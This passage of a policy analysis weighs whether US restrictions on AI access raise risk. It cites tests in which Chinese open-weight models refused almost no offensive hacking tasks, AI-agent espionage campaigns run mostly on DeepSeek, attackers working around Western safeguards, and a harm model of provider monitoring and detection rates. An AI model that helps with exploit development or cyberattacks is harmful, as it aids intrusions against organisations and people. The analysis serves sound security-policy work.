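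Other testers found even fewer refusals. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and simulated attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. UK AISI says safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open-weights models.

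The security firm Irregular has since tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model refused no offensive task and completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. Irregular compared it with GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test that was not identical. Anthropic's own tests suggest a much smaller gap, with GLM-5.3 producing working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent.

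Such tests also measure the most protection that refusals can offer, because anyone with a downloaded copy of the model can fine-tune it to stop refusing. CAISI tested only what users could get by rewording their requests.

### Attacks that used them

Attackers have already used Chinese models against American targets. Over 11 days in October 2026, an espionage group linked to China ran AI agents, mostly on DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike, which calls the group Vapor Panda, confirmed break-ins at nine of them. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* puts the number of American targets at 19, including defence, nuclear and financial organisations.

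It is much less clear that American restrictions pushed the group towards DeepSeek. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says Chinese hackers like DeepSeek because it is powerful, cheap to run and weakly guarded. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the firm's chief analyst adds that they want Western models too but have to work harder to get past the safeguards. Those safeguards apply to users in every country, so if American providers dropped only their country blocks, many of these hackers would probably stay with DeepSeek.

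Attackers can also use monitored American services. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign used Anthropic's coding agent, and TeamT5 found that another group had used it to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. A small Chinese firm that sells hacking tools consulted ChatGPT while trying to decrypt messages stolen from an employee of a Western think tank. The software that Vapor Panda used to direct its agents can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, so the group could switch providers fairly easily.

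The attacks are documented, but it is only plausible that restriction made them worse. Showing that it did would require evidence that the same group would have done less damage with an American account. The group might have done more, since the American models are better at hacking.

### Why people choose Chinese models

By mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the tokens (units of text) on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, according to National Law Review. Roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was OpenRouter's most-used model in the week after its October release, according to the Chinese safety group Fangcun AI, cited in Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

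The 61 per cent figure probably overstates Chinese models' share of the wider market. Large companies often buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider, so their use does not appear in OpenRouter's data. Cheap models also tend to be used for tasks that process a lot of text. If a token from a Chinese model cost a tenth as much as one from an American model, 61 per cent of the tokens would account for only about 14 per cent of the spending. The figure also does not separate American developers from the rest.

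The evidence on American companies is mostly anecdotal. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that US companies using Chinese models increasingly adapt them or train smaller models on their answers, though banks and other regulated firms have been hesitant. Officials worry that the models might contain hidden ways to extract users' data, but nobody has produced solid evidence of this. An American company's use of Qwen to answer customers' questions does not obviously make the country less safe.

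Restriction can hardly be the main reason for this use, because American companies can buy American models. The June 2026 suspension shut them out of one widely available model for 19 days, but Chinese models had already been spreading for well over a year. Price and the freedom to download and modify a model are much better explanations. Foreign customers have another motive, because the US government cannot switch off a model they run themselves.

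Restriction may have contributed in two less direct ways. American developers withhold the weights of their best models, for commercial as well as safety reasons, so a company that wants to run a powerful model on its own servers often has to choose a Chinese one. Chip controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to publish weights, because a developer without enough chips to serve users worldwide can let them run the models on their own hardware. A chip shortage is not the only reason to publish weights, though, since Meta released open-weights models for years without facing any export control.

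The supply of unguarded substitutes may shrink for reasons unrelated to US policy. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The developers' efforts may have little effect. Colville finds in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that a Moonshot model scored only a few points below Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark, even though the company had removed dangerous material from its training data. People who downloaded earlier models also still have them.

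### What a provider no longer sees

A provider that excludes a group can no longer see what its members do unless they get back in. It therefore loses the chance to close their accounts and warn their targets, as Anthropic did in 2025.

The effect of pushing attackers from a monitored American model to an unmonitored substitute depends on how many the provider was catching. Suppose an attacker using a strong American model does ten units of harm if undetected and five if the provider detects them halfway through. The average harm is then nine units if the provider detects 20 per cent of attackers and seven if it detects 60 per cent. If attackers would do eight units of harm with the substitute, switching reduces harm in the first case and increases it in the second. Harm is unchanged at a detection rate of 40 per cent. No provider has published its actual rate.

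Investigators also have other ways to find attackers. CrowdStrike discovered Vapor Panda's campaign without a model provider's records and published an account within days of the period it described. It recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions in Chinese. TeamT5 has obtained logs and scripts from other groups. These sources give defenders some of what a provider would have seen, but usually only after an attack has begun. A security company also cannot cut off the attacker's access to the model.

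Software flaws can also become harder to see. Z.ai published a list of flaws that researchers had found with GLM-5.3, then took it down. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the company will publish future findings through Chinese state databases. Some of the flaws may be in programs that Americans use, and the Chinese government could learn of them first. If the researchers had used an American model, its provider might have noticed what they were finding.

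But Chinese rules on disclosing flaws would apply to researchers in China whichever model they used. Chinese developers also publish little about their safety tests for their own reasons, and US law does not require American companies to tell the public about every incident either. The loss of visibility is documented, since excluding users ends monitoring of those who do not return. This loss may plausibly have caused additional harm in the United States.

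### Repairs that foreigners make

Americans depend on software that people in other countries maintain and test. For example, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and his colleagues at INRIA, a French research institute, discovered the FREAK vulnerability, and their warning led to repairs to American browsers. If an export rule had kept the researchers from the tools they needed, Americans might have remained exposed for longer.

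AI could make this dependence more important. In August, Z.ai's list contained 2,436 findings, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The 1,097 most serious affected 269 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. A security company submitted more than half of the findings, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted others, so human researchers deserve much of the credit. The list shows that people outside the United States are examining a lot of shared software, and some of them would presumably do it better with a stronger model.

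Commey includes this benefit in his model of withholding. Additional maintainers know different programs and languages, so giving one American company more copies of a model does not fully replace them. Withholding could plausibly leave flaws in American systems unrepaired, but nobody has traced such a flaw to the June suspension.

The main reason to doubt that restriction has added much risk is that finding flaws may no longer be what limits defenders. On Z.ai's list, 98 per cent of findings were still under embargo, which usually means that researchers are withholding details until the flaw is fixed. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI already finds weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them. A foreign maintainer with a stronger model might mainly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws, unless the model also writes and tests good fixes.

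Trusted access could cover many foreign maintainers, because providers can check their years of public code contributions. American maintainers can also repair open-source code when its usual maintainer is slow. These options reduce the harm from a broad restriction, but they do little for maintainers of small projects that providers haven't heard of.

### Intermediaries at home

A restriction based on location makes an address in the trusted country valuable. A foreign buyer can pay an American company to order chips, or pay an American to open an account and pass on requests. The guilty pleas in the Texas chip case confirm that such businesses exist. Their customers' activity appears to come from inside the United States, which makes suppliers less suspicious of it.

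US sanctions bar companies from employing North Koreans, and many companies check where their remote workers are. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, so it also harmed people with no connection to North Korea or its workers.

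Reselling AI accounts could similarly create a market for stolen identities and payment cards. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation complaint suggest that demand exists, but they don't show how many Americans helped or whose details were used.

Domestic intermediaries are also easier to police, because American agents can search a warehouse and arrest its owner much more easily in Texas than in Malaysia. If a restriction moves an existing smuggling route from Malaysia to Texas, it may bring more crime into the United States but make the route easier to close. Domestic chip intermediaries are documented, but it is speculative to claim that they have made Americans less safe, beyond helping foreign buyers get the chips.

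### Which quantities anyone has measured

Nobody has measured the share of malicious users who evade a restriction (e), the harm each evader does (h_e) or the average harm done by those the restriction shuts out (h_s).

None of the closest figures measures e, the share of malicious users who get through. They are counts of smuggled chips, scientists' abstracts, and accounts that Anthropic caught.

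Of the two espionage campaigns, one is relevant to h_e and the other to h_s. The group that evaded Anthropic's block attacked roughly 30 organisations, while Vapor Panda, working mostly with a substitute, attacked more than 200. These figures are hard to compare because different groups ran the campaigns a year apart with different software, and Vapor Panda may never have wanted an American account. The number of targets is also a poor measure of damage, since one stolen weapons design could matter more than a hundred failed logins. Tests have shown what Chinese models can do and how rarely they refuse, which puts some limits on h_s but does not determine its value.

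Even with good estimates of all three, answering the question would also require an estimate of h_m, the harm the same users would do on the monitored service if nobody shut them out. A provider could begin to estimate h_m by recording, for each account it closes, how far the user had got and what happened to the targets.
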